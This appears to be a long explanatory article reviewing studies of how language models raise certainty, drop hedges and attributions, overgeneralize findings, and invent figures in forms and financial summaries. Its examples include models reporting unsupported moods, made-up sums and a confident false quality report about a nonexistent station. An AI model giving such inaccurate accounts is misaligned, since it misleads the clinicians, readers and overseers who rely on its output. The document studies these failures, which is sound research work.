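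Dropping an attribution has a similar effect. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the US dispute over banning TikTok, then asked questions that a reporter might ask. One answer presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. A reporter who doesn't know that a senator made the claim can't weigh the senator's motives. Other answers used phrases such as "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement, but one researcher did all the checking, so the rate is only a rough guide.

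The last common edit turns a past-tense finding into a general truth. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, by Peters and Chin-Yee, gives an example from a trial in which drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 summarized this as coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The summary extends a result about the people in one trial to coffee drinkers in general, which requires more evidence than the researchers said they had.

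Scientists may underestimate how much this change of tense matters to the public. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate differently worded research conclusions. Laypeople judged general statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" to be more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A scientist who approves a model's summary may therefore not realize how broadly other people will read it.

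A single rewrite can combine several of these edits. In another example from Belem and colleagues, researchers concluded that 12 weeks of vitamin D and exercise "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in elderly women with diabetes and low vitamin D. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the programme "significantly reduced" abdominal fat. This turned a prediction into a measured result, and "significantly" implies a statistical test that isn't in the original sentence.

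### How often a rewritten sentence changes

To measure how common these changes are, Belem and colleagues used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences for expressing uncertainty. Each model paraphrased every sentence, rewrote the scientific ones as a *New York Times* journalist might, and simplified the X-ray ones for patients.

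Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each rewrite or its original sounded more certain, without being told which was which. The researchers tested these judgments against people's. They counted a sentence as changed if the judge model found even a slight difference. The table shows the percentage of sentences that changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
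|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The paraphrasing results for science are perhaps the most surprising, since a paraphrase doesn't have to be shorter or livelier than the original. Every model did worse when rewriting the text as news. Claude and Gemini adopted stock phrases of science journalism such as "Researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find".

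Most of the changes were slight. When the researchers counted only sentences that the judge model rated as clearly more certain or clearly less certain, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. A slight change may not matter in a magazine article, but it could matter in an X-ray report if it affects whether a doctor orders another scan.

The changes also tended to raise certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both science and radiology. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty about as often as it lowered it on science (a ratio of 0.9), but three times as often on radiology. Llama 3.3 was even on science and was the only model that mostly lowered certainty on radiology, with a ratio of 0.6.

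Models might lean towards certainty simply because the original sentences were full of hedges, which leave more room to raise certainty than to lower it. To check this, the researchers ranked the originals by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain sentences but lowered that of only 20–50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the sentences already among the most certain. In one paraphrase, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

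In longer texts, fewer claims changed. When the models paraphrased or summarized 500 whole abstracts, 15–25% of the claims that remained changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by ratios of 3:1 to 11:1. For 800 full sets of X-ray findings, only 2–5% of sentences changed. Most sentences in such findings are plain descriptions without hedges, such as "the right lung is clear". The method for matching claims between long texts has had less testing than the sentence comparison.

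### Rewriting a rewrite

A hospital might use one model to condense an X-ray report for a discharge summary and another to turn that summary into a letter to the patient. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, then comparing each version with the original.

Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first paraphrase, but X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, and this share generally rose by 13 to 20 percentage points across the models. The share of sentences that had become less certain stayed roughly flat, and was below 15% for every model except Llama 3.3.

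One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning fluid around the lungs. In later versions the effusions "may be present" and then "are present". Another sentence began with a shadow that "could represent an early pneumonia". In later versions signs of infection were "suggested by" the shadow and then "evidenced by" it. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one might accept every change.

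The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific ones, so each round could remove more of them. That may explain why the X-ray sentences kept sounding more certain, but the researchers didn't test it. A system that produces each new version from the original report should avoid much of this increase, because the original hedges are still in the model's input.

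### Larger models and human journalists

Small models might make more of these mistakes than large ones, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three of the families. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each model made more certain and the percentage it made less certain.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-ray paraphrase: more certain | X-ray paraphrase: less certain |
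|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger Claude models did better on news, where the total fell from 74.8% for Haiku to 55.7% for Opus, but hardly better on X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 changed slightly more news sentences than GPT-5.4 nano did, but it lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. Certainty inflation is therefore common among large models but not universal, and a model that avoids it can still misreport its source by adding doubts the source doesn't contain. The tests ran between March and May 2026 and don't cover models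 released since.

Journalists overstate findings too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that the media inflate around 30% of scientific findings. They took their scientific sentences from a collection that pairs each one with a sentence from a real news story. The same judge model found a change in certainty in 23.9% of these pairs, compared with 44.3–75.3% for the five models' news versions.

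The researchers acknowledge that this wasn't a controlled comparison. The journalists were writing whole stories, often with more context than one sentence, and nobody had asked them to rewrite that sentence. The researchers also kept only the pairs that annotators had rated as close matches, which may have favored the journalists by removing some of their worst exaggerations. A fairer test would give people and models the same sentences and instructions. Still, the figures suggest that the models did more than reproduce the average habits of science journalists.

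### Hedges in patient records

In a medical record, a hedge often affects what the next doctor does. A doctor may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but treat "pneumonia" immediately. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 documents from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, and marked 9,184 mentions of a condition or finding together with the words that showed its status.

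They sorted the mentions into five levels. A condition could be absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("cannot exclude"), unresolved ("unclear") or under investigation ("rule out"). In a doctor's notes, "rule out pneumonia" usually means that someone still has to check for pneumonia, though it may sound like good news to a layperson.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B then summarized each document for a clinician taking over the patient's care and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. Depending on the model and the task, they left out between 45% and 67% of the mentions entirely. Any summary leaves things out, but one that omits "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism" may also remove the reason for a test.

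Of the mentions that remained, the models kept the original level of certainty for only 34–46%. They made 38–45% definite by removing the hedge or other status word. They moved another 4–6% part of the way towards certainty and increased the hedging in only 1–2%. These categories don't account for the other 8–16%.

The figures for definite statements need careful reading because more than a third of the marked mentions were negations. Removing "no evidence of" from "no evidence of pneumonia" would reverse the meaning, which is a different and worse error than certainty inflation. Du and colleagues don't report results for each level, so it is unclear how often this happened. Some apparent losses may come from the scoring. The list of words for absence includes "no" and "free of" but not "did not". If the scoring program searched the outputs for the same words, it would have counted "the scan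 did not show pneumonia" as a lost negation. Such rewording is especially likely in letters to patients, which scored worse than summaries for every model.

These results have a different denominator from the 2–5% that Belem and colleagues found for full X-ray findings, so they look far worse but aren't directly comparable. Belem and colleagues counted every sentence, including plain descriptions, while Du and colleagues counted only conditions with a hedge or a negation. A report with thirty plain sentences and two hedged ones could lose both hedges and still have only about 6% of its sentences changed. The share of hedges preserved is more useful to a doctor deciding on the next test.

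### Findings that outgrow their samples

A summary can keep words such as "may" and "suggests" and still overstate a study by widening the group it applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models, made from 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles in leading journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
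- stated a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

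Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained broad conclusions. The table shows how many of the models' summaries contained them under three different prompts. The first asked only for a summary, the second told the model to work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
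| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, though all of them are now out of date. Claude models came closest to the originals. Their differences from the abstracts weren't statistically significant, but they may still have tended to generalize. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested only with the simple prompt, produced broad conclusions in 40 summaries, twice as many as the abstracts had.

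Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries were about as restrained as the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by several GPT-4 versions and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. An odds ratio overstates the difference in percentages. If half of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, for example, a ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 83% of the models' summaries did.

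This comparison is closer than the one with news stories, because people and models summarized the same articles. But the experts knew their audience, while the researchers didn't tell the models what role to take or who would read the summaries. University press offices, which have reasons to promote their universities' research, might do no better than the models.

Some broad conclusions are correct, because some findings do apply to most patients, and readers want to know what a study means for them. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a study's authors had drawn each conclusion, not whether the evidence supported it.

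Abstracts can state findings more strongly than the articles they introduce. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B rate how strongly each section of over 14,000 articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion section. A model that can read only the abstract, perhaps because of a paywall, may therefore overstate a study even if it preserves every hedge in the abstract.

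### From speech to formal prose

People hedge differently in speech than in writing, and models may treat the two kinds of hedges differently. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) studied transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about medicine. They counted conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "I feel that" and "I wonder", separately from formal ones, such as "it is considered that" and "not necessarily".

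When a small Qwen2 model summarized the transcripts, conversational hedges fell from about 46 per thousand words to 9. Formal hedges rose, but only to about 5 per thousand words, too few to make up for the loss. Conversational hedges also fell with a system that retrieves relevant passages instead of summarizing the whole transcript, but formal hedges didn't change significantly.

Words of certainty also became less common in the summaries, so the loss of hedges alone doesn't show that the summaries sounded surer than the speakers. The model seems to have turned hesitant speech into tidy explanatory prose, removing emphasis along with doubt. Some of the lost hedges may also have expressed little doubt. *Nanka*, which the researchers translate as "kind of", is often a filler in spoken Japanese, and their method of counting words from a list didn't separate fillers from real doubt.

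The summaries misled another model that had to judge whether each video was medically sound. With the full transcripts, it missed 1 of the 64 misleading videos, but with the summaries it missed 32. Wake and colleagues suggest that summarizing made the videos seem more coherent and authoritative. The loss of conversational hedges may have contributed, but the summaries also lost emotional language and personal context, and the experiment didn't separate these effects.

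### Asking models to keep the hedges

Asking a model to be accurate can backfire. In tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple prompt, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The researchers speculate that mentioning inaccuracies makes them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Models may also not treat a broad present-tense claim as an inaccuracy unless the prompt says it is one.

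Belem and colleagues had more success with short instructions, which they added one at a time. They first asked the models to preserve the text's meaning, then also asked them not to hallucinate. Together these instructions reduced the number of changed sentences, but the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. When the researchers added "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text," increases and decreases became about equally common.

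With all three instructions, certainty still changed in 40.1% of scientific paraphrases, down from 50.6%, and in 41.9% of news versions, down from 64.3%. About 19 of every 100 paraphrased sentences sounded more certain than the original, and 21 sounded less certain. The average change would be close to zero, which can give a false impression of success, but a reader who relied on one of the 19 would still get a claim that sounded more certain than its source.

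Du and colleagues gave their models a longer set of rules, including "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements." The table shows the percentage of retained mentions that kept their original level or became definite, with and without the rules.

| Model and job | Level kept, no rules | Level kept, with rules | Made definite, no rules | Made definite, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
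| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary for clinician | 43.3 | 62.5 | 41.9 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary for clinician | 45.6 | 62.5 | 38.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, summary for clinician | 44.4 | 56.2 | 37.9 | 29.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrite for patient | 33.6 | 43.4 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite for patient | 39.0 | 46.1 | 42.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, rewrite for patient | 37.8 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 34.4 |

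The rules helped in every case, but the best result was only about 63%. They helped least in rewrites for patients, who are also the readers least able to notice that a diagnosis was only a possibility.

Changing the temperature setting isn't a dependable fix. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased changes in certainty by 9–20%, mostly towards greater certainty. The two teams tested different models and measured different faults, so a setting that helps a model preserve a study's scope may still make it drop the study's hedges.

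Models often lose hedges they can recognize. Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash short extracts and asked it directly for the level of each of 500 mentions. It was right 78% of the time.

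## How figures appear where the source gives none

When a model writes "75%" for "probably", it is converting a word in the source. The figure of twelve struggling stores in the sales summary had no such basis, because the memo mentioned only trouble in the north. Experiments suggest two ways a model can come to invent a figure. It may have to fill in a form that has no option for missing information, or it may have learned from its training examples that a certain kind of document usually contains certain figures.

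### Forms that must be filled in

Companies often want a model's answer as data that other software can read. The usual format is JSON, which pairs names with values, as in `{"region": "north", "stores": 40}`. A developer writes a schema that lists the fields and what each one accepts, such as a number, any text, or one option from a fixed list. The developer can also make a field required, so that an answer without it is invalid.

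Suppose a report says only that "revenue rose strongly", and the output schema requires a number in the field `growth_percent`. The model can't enter "strongly" or skip the field, so any valid answer is a figure that the report doesn't give.

Many services enforce the schema while the model writes. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says that answers will follow the schema and include every required field, except when the model refuses for safety reasons or the answer runs out of space. In this method, called constrained decoding, the provider turns the schema into rules that limit which tokens the model can choose at each step (*ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Strict tool use* page describes the same approach for tool calls.

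In effect, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest. If *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for a permitted token *t*, the new probability is

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / (total probability of all permitted tokens).

Suppose that when the model reaches `growth_percent`, it assigns a probability of 0.90 to starting a phrase such as "not stated", 0.05 to "12", 0.03 to "15" and 0.02 to "20". The field accepts only numbers, so their probabilities rise to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A user who sees the finished form can't tell that "not stated" was by far the most likely answer.

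Constrained decoding guarantees the format of an answer but not its content. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on questions whose answers were in the source. The models nearly always followed the schema, but the best got only 83.0% of the values exactly right on ordinary text.

A model doesn't have to invent a figure for a required field if the developer allows the field to contain null, JSON's marker for an empty value. When OpenAI launched its structured outputs feature in August 2024, developers had to list every field as required, as Willison noted in *openai structured outputs*. A forum thread, *API rejects valid JSON schema*, quotes OpenAI's advice for imitating an optional field, which is to let it hold either its normal type or null. If a developer declares `growth_percent` as a plain number instead, the model has to supply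 a number even when the source gives none.

Null is an escape value, a permitted entry that means the source doesn't give the information. In a field with fixed options, the escape value might be "insufficient evidence".

### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether forms make models invent answers that they would decline to give in prose. Thirteen models read social media posts with their like and reply counts, but not the text of the replies. The models then had to describe how people were reacting, which nobody could know from the counts.

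Each model answered in prose, in a form that allowed a non-answer in every field, and in a form that required specific answers. The forms asked for the overall mood, the main themes and a representative reaction. Any specific answer was an invention, so a program could score the forms. A judge model scored the prose. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained inventions, usually from 40 trials.

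| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 (e4B) | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Five other open models | 95–100 | 100 | 100 |

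GPT-5.5 almost always answered that it had no information about the replies when it could respond in prose, but it invented an answer every time when it had to fill in required fields. For example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given.

Usman concludes that the form itself causes the inventions. This fits GPT-5.5 very well, since only the format changed, but it fits the other models less well. The nine open-weight models already invented reactions in 65–100% of their prose answers, so the form could add little. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, inventing nothing when the fields were required.

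### Escape values and instructions

When the source gave no answer, GPT-5.5 always used escape values such as null, and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open models mostly invented answers anyway. Adding null to a schema therefore makes it possible to mark an answer as missing, but it doesn't stop many models from inventing one.

These forms were only requested, so a model could still refuse in prose. Usman therefore repeated the test on five open models with constrained decoding, which prevented this. The models invented answers in 98–100% of trials without escape values and in all 200 trials with them.

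In those 200 trials, no model used an escape value for the mood, the themes or the representative reaction. Two models used one a total of 12 times in a fourth field, for how controversial the post was. In a typical case, the model entered "positive" for the mood, quoted a reaction that nobody had written, and entered "insufficient evidence" for the controversy. At least these two models could produce the escape value, so a technical obstacle doesn't explain why they didn't use it in the other fields. Usman suggests that models use it only where they don't have to give up an answer, but 12 cases from two models are weak evidence for that.

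Telling the model not to guess didn't reliably help either. In an earlier version of the prose task, an instruction not to infer people's sentiment cut inventions from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of the six models Usman tried, including GPT-5.5, which still invented an answer every time. Phi-4's inventions fell from 100% to 0% because it returned a form full of nulls, and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly avoided inventing answers with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, but the change in GPT-5.5 is large enough to matter. A team that tests its instructions in prose and later switches to a form could lose the benefit without noticing.

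### Refusals and the Claude models

The three Claude models reacted differently to required fields. Haiku, the smallest, refused in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form honestly. Sonnet filled it in and invented answers 90% of the time. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials and invented answers in 13%. Usman attributes these differences to training, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how the models were trained.

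A second test used customer support tickets with details such as priority and number of earlier contacts. The ticket included a note that nobody had transcribed the customer's call, but the form had fields for the customer's mood, main complaints and a representative quotation. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in prose but invented answers 100% of the time when the fields were required. This time, none of the Claude models invented anything. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time. When the ticket included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in the form correctly, so the refusals didn't come from general caution.

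Sonnet's results show that a model can invent values on one form but not on another. Anthropic warns on its *define tools* page that Haiku models may infer missing values in tool calls, but Haiku never invented an answer when Usman's forms had required fields and no escape values. Developers should therefore test a model on the form it will fill in.

Refusing can also cause problems. Software that expects JSON treats a paragraph of prose as an error, which could stop a batch of thousands of invoices, while an invented value raises no error. In Usman's main test, only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both inventions and broken forms. In the ticket test, Opus returned valid JSON in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This is a partial solution, since the output doesn't match the schema but a developer can write software that recognizes it.

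### From moods to numbers

The fields in Usman's tests were for moods, themes and quotations, not numbers. The claim that models would treat `growth_percent` the same way is therefore an inference.

The ticket test gives the best reason to expect models to invent figures when the source gives none. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. It invented complaints in only 3 trials and never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that field. A number field has no room for such a disclaimer, so it is more like the mood field than the quotation field. But a model might guess that a customer is "frustrated" more readily than it would make up a growth rate, so it might refuse more often when asked for a number.

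Other evidence is closer to the case of invented figures but still inconclusive. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory system in which the model Qwen3-32B had to enter equipment names in tool calls. Across 72 calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. In one case, it searched for failures at a nonexistent station called BOND-1, got no results, and reported that quality there was excellent. The identifiers were names in text fields, but this case shows how one invented entry can lead to a confident false conclusion.

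Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) say the characteristic failure on dense forms, including tax forms, is inventing a value for a blank field. Their benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* but unrelated to the one by Ferguson and colleagues, combines these inventions with other mistakes, such as missed checkboxes, in its scores for these documents. *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a post on a developers' forum, reports that GPT-5.2 filled an invoice form with made-up values when the input was empty. The poster couldn't reproduce this through OpenAI's programming interface, so the report is weak evidence.

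Sometimes developers tell the model to supply a value when the source gives none. The prompt for the medical timelines described earlier told the model to approximate a time if the case report didn't include one. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models to fill required fields with defaults when they can't find the information. The default for text is a row of hash marks, which a reader will recognize as a placeholder, but the default for a fixed list can be the first option, which looks like a real answer. If a form listed growth as "0–5%", "5–10%" and so on, a model that defaulted to the first option would record "0–5%" for a company whose report never mentioned growth.

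### Three ways to record "revenue rose strongly"

If a company says its revenue rose but gives no figure, and `growth_percent` accepts only a number, the model might enter 12. Suppose the database also holds three companies that reported growth of 3%, 4% and 5%. The invented 12% raises the average from 4% to 6%, and nobody using the database can tell which of the four figures is invented. A default of 0 would be no better, because it would lower the average to 3% and record flat revenue for a company that said its revenue rose.

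If the field also accepts null, the average stays at 4%, and the software can report that it covers three of the four companies. This is much safer, but it loses information. A search for companies with rising revenue would miss the fourth, and the average may be too low because it leaves out a company that described its growth as strong. Null alone also doesn't show whether the report was vague about revenue, didn't mention it, or gave a figure that the model overlooked.

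A third option is to replace the single field with a small record that keeps the source's words and has room for a range:

```
{
  "source_words": "revenue rose strongly",
  "percent_low": null,
  "percent_high": null
}
```

If the report had given revenue growth as 8–10%, the model could enter 8 and 10 as the lower and upper limits. If it had given revenue of 80 million for one year and 100 million for the next, the model could calculate growth of 25% and enter 25 for both limits. "Rose strongly" supports a lower limit of zero at most, because "rose" rules out a fall. If the model entered 10 and 20 because strong growth often falls in that range, it would have invented both numbers.

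A model can still invent a range in the record, especially since many models ignore escape values such as null. But the record makes the invention easier to catch, because a reviewer who sees "revenue rose strongly" beside a range of 10–20% can tell that the words don't support it. However, software can't average words, so a developer who needs only a total may reasonably choose a number-or-null field.

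Whichever form the developer chooses, the instructions should define exactly when to use the escape value. Murin (2026) shows why in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, which compares two GPT-5.4 models' answers under three differently worded prompts for the same form. The models read hospital discharge summaries and answered 17 questions with "yes", "no" (explicitly ruled out in the summary) or "not documented" (not mentioned).

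When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", most of the disagreement between the prompts' answers disappeared. The answers had therefore differed mainly on whether a summary ruled something out or didn't mention it. For `growth_percent`, the instructions should specify whether null covers vague statements such as "rose strongly" or only reports that don't mention growth.

### Figures learned from financial prose

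A model can also invent figures in ordinary prose, where no form requires them. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, studied this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialized set of examples. They compared three versions:

- the original model
- a version tuned on about 1,000 examples of financial language tasks, such as summarizing reports and listing risks
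- a version tuned on those examples plus about 500 questions on financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises

Each version summarized 240 financial texts. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, such as sums of money, though some included percentages. On this half, the original model invented currency figures in one of its 120 summaries (0.8%). The version tuned on financial language did so in 96.7% of its summaries, and the version with added questions and calculations did so in 90.0%.

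In one example, an excerpt from a company's annual report gave only one figure, a 142% rise in data center revenue. The original model repeated it correctly. The version tuned on financial language replaced it with growth of 13% and invented two sums, revenue of USD 1.3 billion and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million.

The same figures turned up in summaries of unrelated texts. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of summaries by the version tuned on financial language, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of those by the version with calculations. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the first version's summaries and 80% of the second's. The original model never produced these. Li and Liu call this template injection, because the model seems to insert memorized phrases and figures regardless of the source text.

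The training examples are the likely source of the figures, especially since the two tuned versions favoured different numbers, but this hasn't been established. The examples may have contained those exact amounts, or they may only have taught the models that a financial summary should mention revenue and cash flow. Searching the examples for the repeated amounts would help show which explanation is right.

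Weak arithmetic doesn't explain the invented figures, because the original model was by far the most careful summarizer despite being poor at calculation. In a separate test of 50 financial calculations, it got none within 1% of the right answer, while a version tuned only on calculations got 32% of them that close.

Tuning on financial language raised the model's score for listing key points from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5 but lowered its score for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6. A company that tested only the listing of key points would have thought the tuning had worked.

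### Three levels of detectability

Li and Liu sorted unsupported claims by how hard they are to detect. Level 1 covers invented amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which a program can find by searching for currency signs and codes. Level 2 covers amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion", which a program has to compare with the numbers in the source. Level 3 covers invented percentages and claims that imply a quantity without giving an amount, such as "maintained stable debt levels". Detecting these requires some understanding of what the source and the summary mean.

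The table shows the percentage of all 240 summaries that the program flagged at each level.

| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 | 3.3 | 17.9 |
| Financial language | 82.5 | 34.6 | 3.8 |
| Financial language, questions and calculations | 90.8 | 45.8 | 13.3 |

The abstract gives the level 1 figure in the last row as 98% instead of 90.8%, but the detailed counts support 90.8%. Another table in the paper puts the original model's level 1 rate at 5.8%.

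Only the level 1 results are reliable. Two people checked a sample of the summaries, and the program had missed about 1% of the level 1 inventions they both identified, but nearly half of those at levels 2 and 3. It also mistook faithful paraphrases for inventions, such as a summary repeating the source's statement that margins "remained stable". These errors explain why the original model has the highest rate at level 3. Some of the original model's level 1 cases were also false alarms, where it had correctly copied a dollar amount from the source.

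### More examples or different examples

The version with calculations had trained on about 3,500 examples, compared with 1,000 for the version tuned only on financial language. To test whether the number of examples mattered, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial language alone. It invented currency figures in 64.6% of its summaries, compared with 82.5% for the version trained on 1,000 such examples and 90.8% for the version with calculations. Li and Liu conclude that the added material, especially the calculations, made invented figures more common.

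This control is weaker than it looks because the new version often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented figures. Its rate of 64.6% is therefore artificially low, and the 26-point gap between it and the mixed version is probably too large. Li and Liu acknowledge the problem when they compare the new version with the smaller language-only version, but say it doesn't affect the comparison with the mixed version, even though that comparison uses the same low figure.

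The calculations also didn't make the model worse on texts without absolute amounts, where its rate was 90.0%, compared with 96.7% without the calculations. The overall increase came from texts with amounts, where the rate rose from 69.2% to 91.7%. The experiment gives strong evidence that this financial tuning taught the model to invent figures, but the effect of the calculations remains uncertain.

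Li and Liu tuned Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on synthetic examples they made themselves. Larger, newer models or better examples might give much lower rates. A company that tunes its own model can easily repeat the basic test by asking for summaries of texts without amounts and checking for recurring figures. Li and Liu suggest treating any invented figure that appears in more than 10% of summaries, whatever the source, as a fault to fix before using the model.

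## Why models add precision

Li and Liu could trace the invented sums to financial fine-tuning because they had the same model before and after it. Researchers who study commercial models usually see only the finished model, so they have to infer why it writes "is" for "may be" or "75%" for "probably". A form that accepts only numbers explains some cases, but models also add precision when they can write anything.

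### Recognizing a hedge and keeping it

Failure to recognize hedges doesn't seem to fully explain why models drop them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly, it labelled the certainty of 78.4% of conditions correctly. Yet it kept the original level of certainty for only 46% of the mentions it retained in summaries for clinicians and 39% in rewrites for patients.

The model lost the hedge in 54 of every 100 mentions when it wrote summaries and in 61 when it rewrote text for patients. It would have mislabelled about 22 hedges in every 100 mentions, so even if it lost all of those, misreading would explain at most about 40% of the losses.

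The model also made different types of error in labelling and rewriting. When labelling, it did best on conditions that the record ruled out and worst on "possible" ones, which are easy to confuse with "probable". In rewriting, most of the losses came from removing the hedge or other status word altogether. Partial shifts, such as "possible pneumonia" becoming "probable pneumonia", were rare, though they would have been common if the same confusion had caused the losses.

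Some of the labelling mistakes may come from the benchmark's extraction program rather than the model. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked a sample of the benchmark and found that the program had extracted the condition and its status word correctly in 82% of cases.

Gemini also kept more hedges when the prompt told it to. The prompt didn't explain what any hedge meant, so the model could presumably already interpret the extra ones it kept.

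The labelling test was easier than summarizing in one respect, because it pointed the model to a single condition in a short extract and defined the five levels, whereas a summarizer has to pick out "possible" from hundreds of other words. Du and colleagues think the model prioritizes fluency and brevity over hedges. That fits the results but doesn't explain how the model acquired those priorities.

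### The model's own view of the claim

A model might also strengthen claims that match its beliefs and weaken those that don't. Researchers count a claim as a model's belief if the model endorses it when asked, without implying that the model believes things as a person does.

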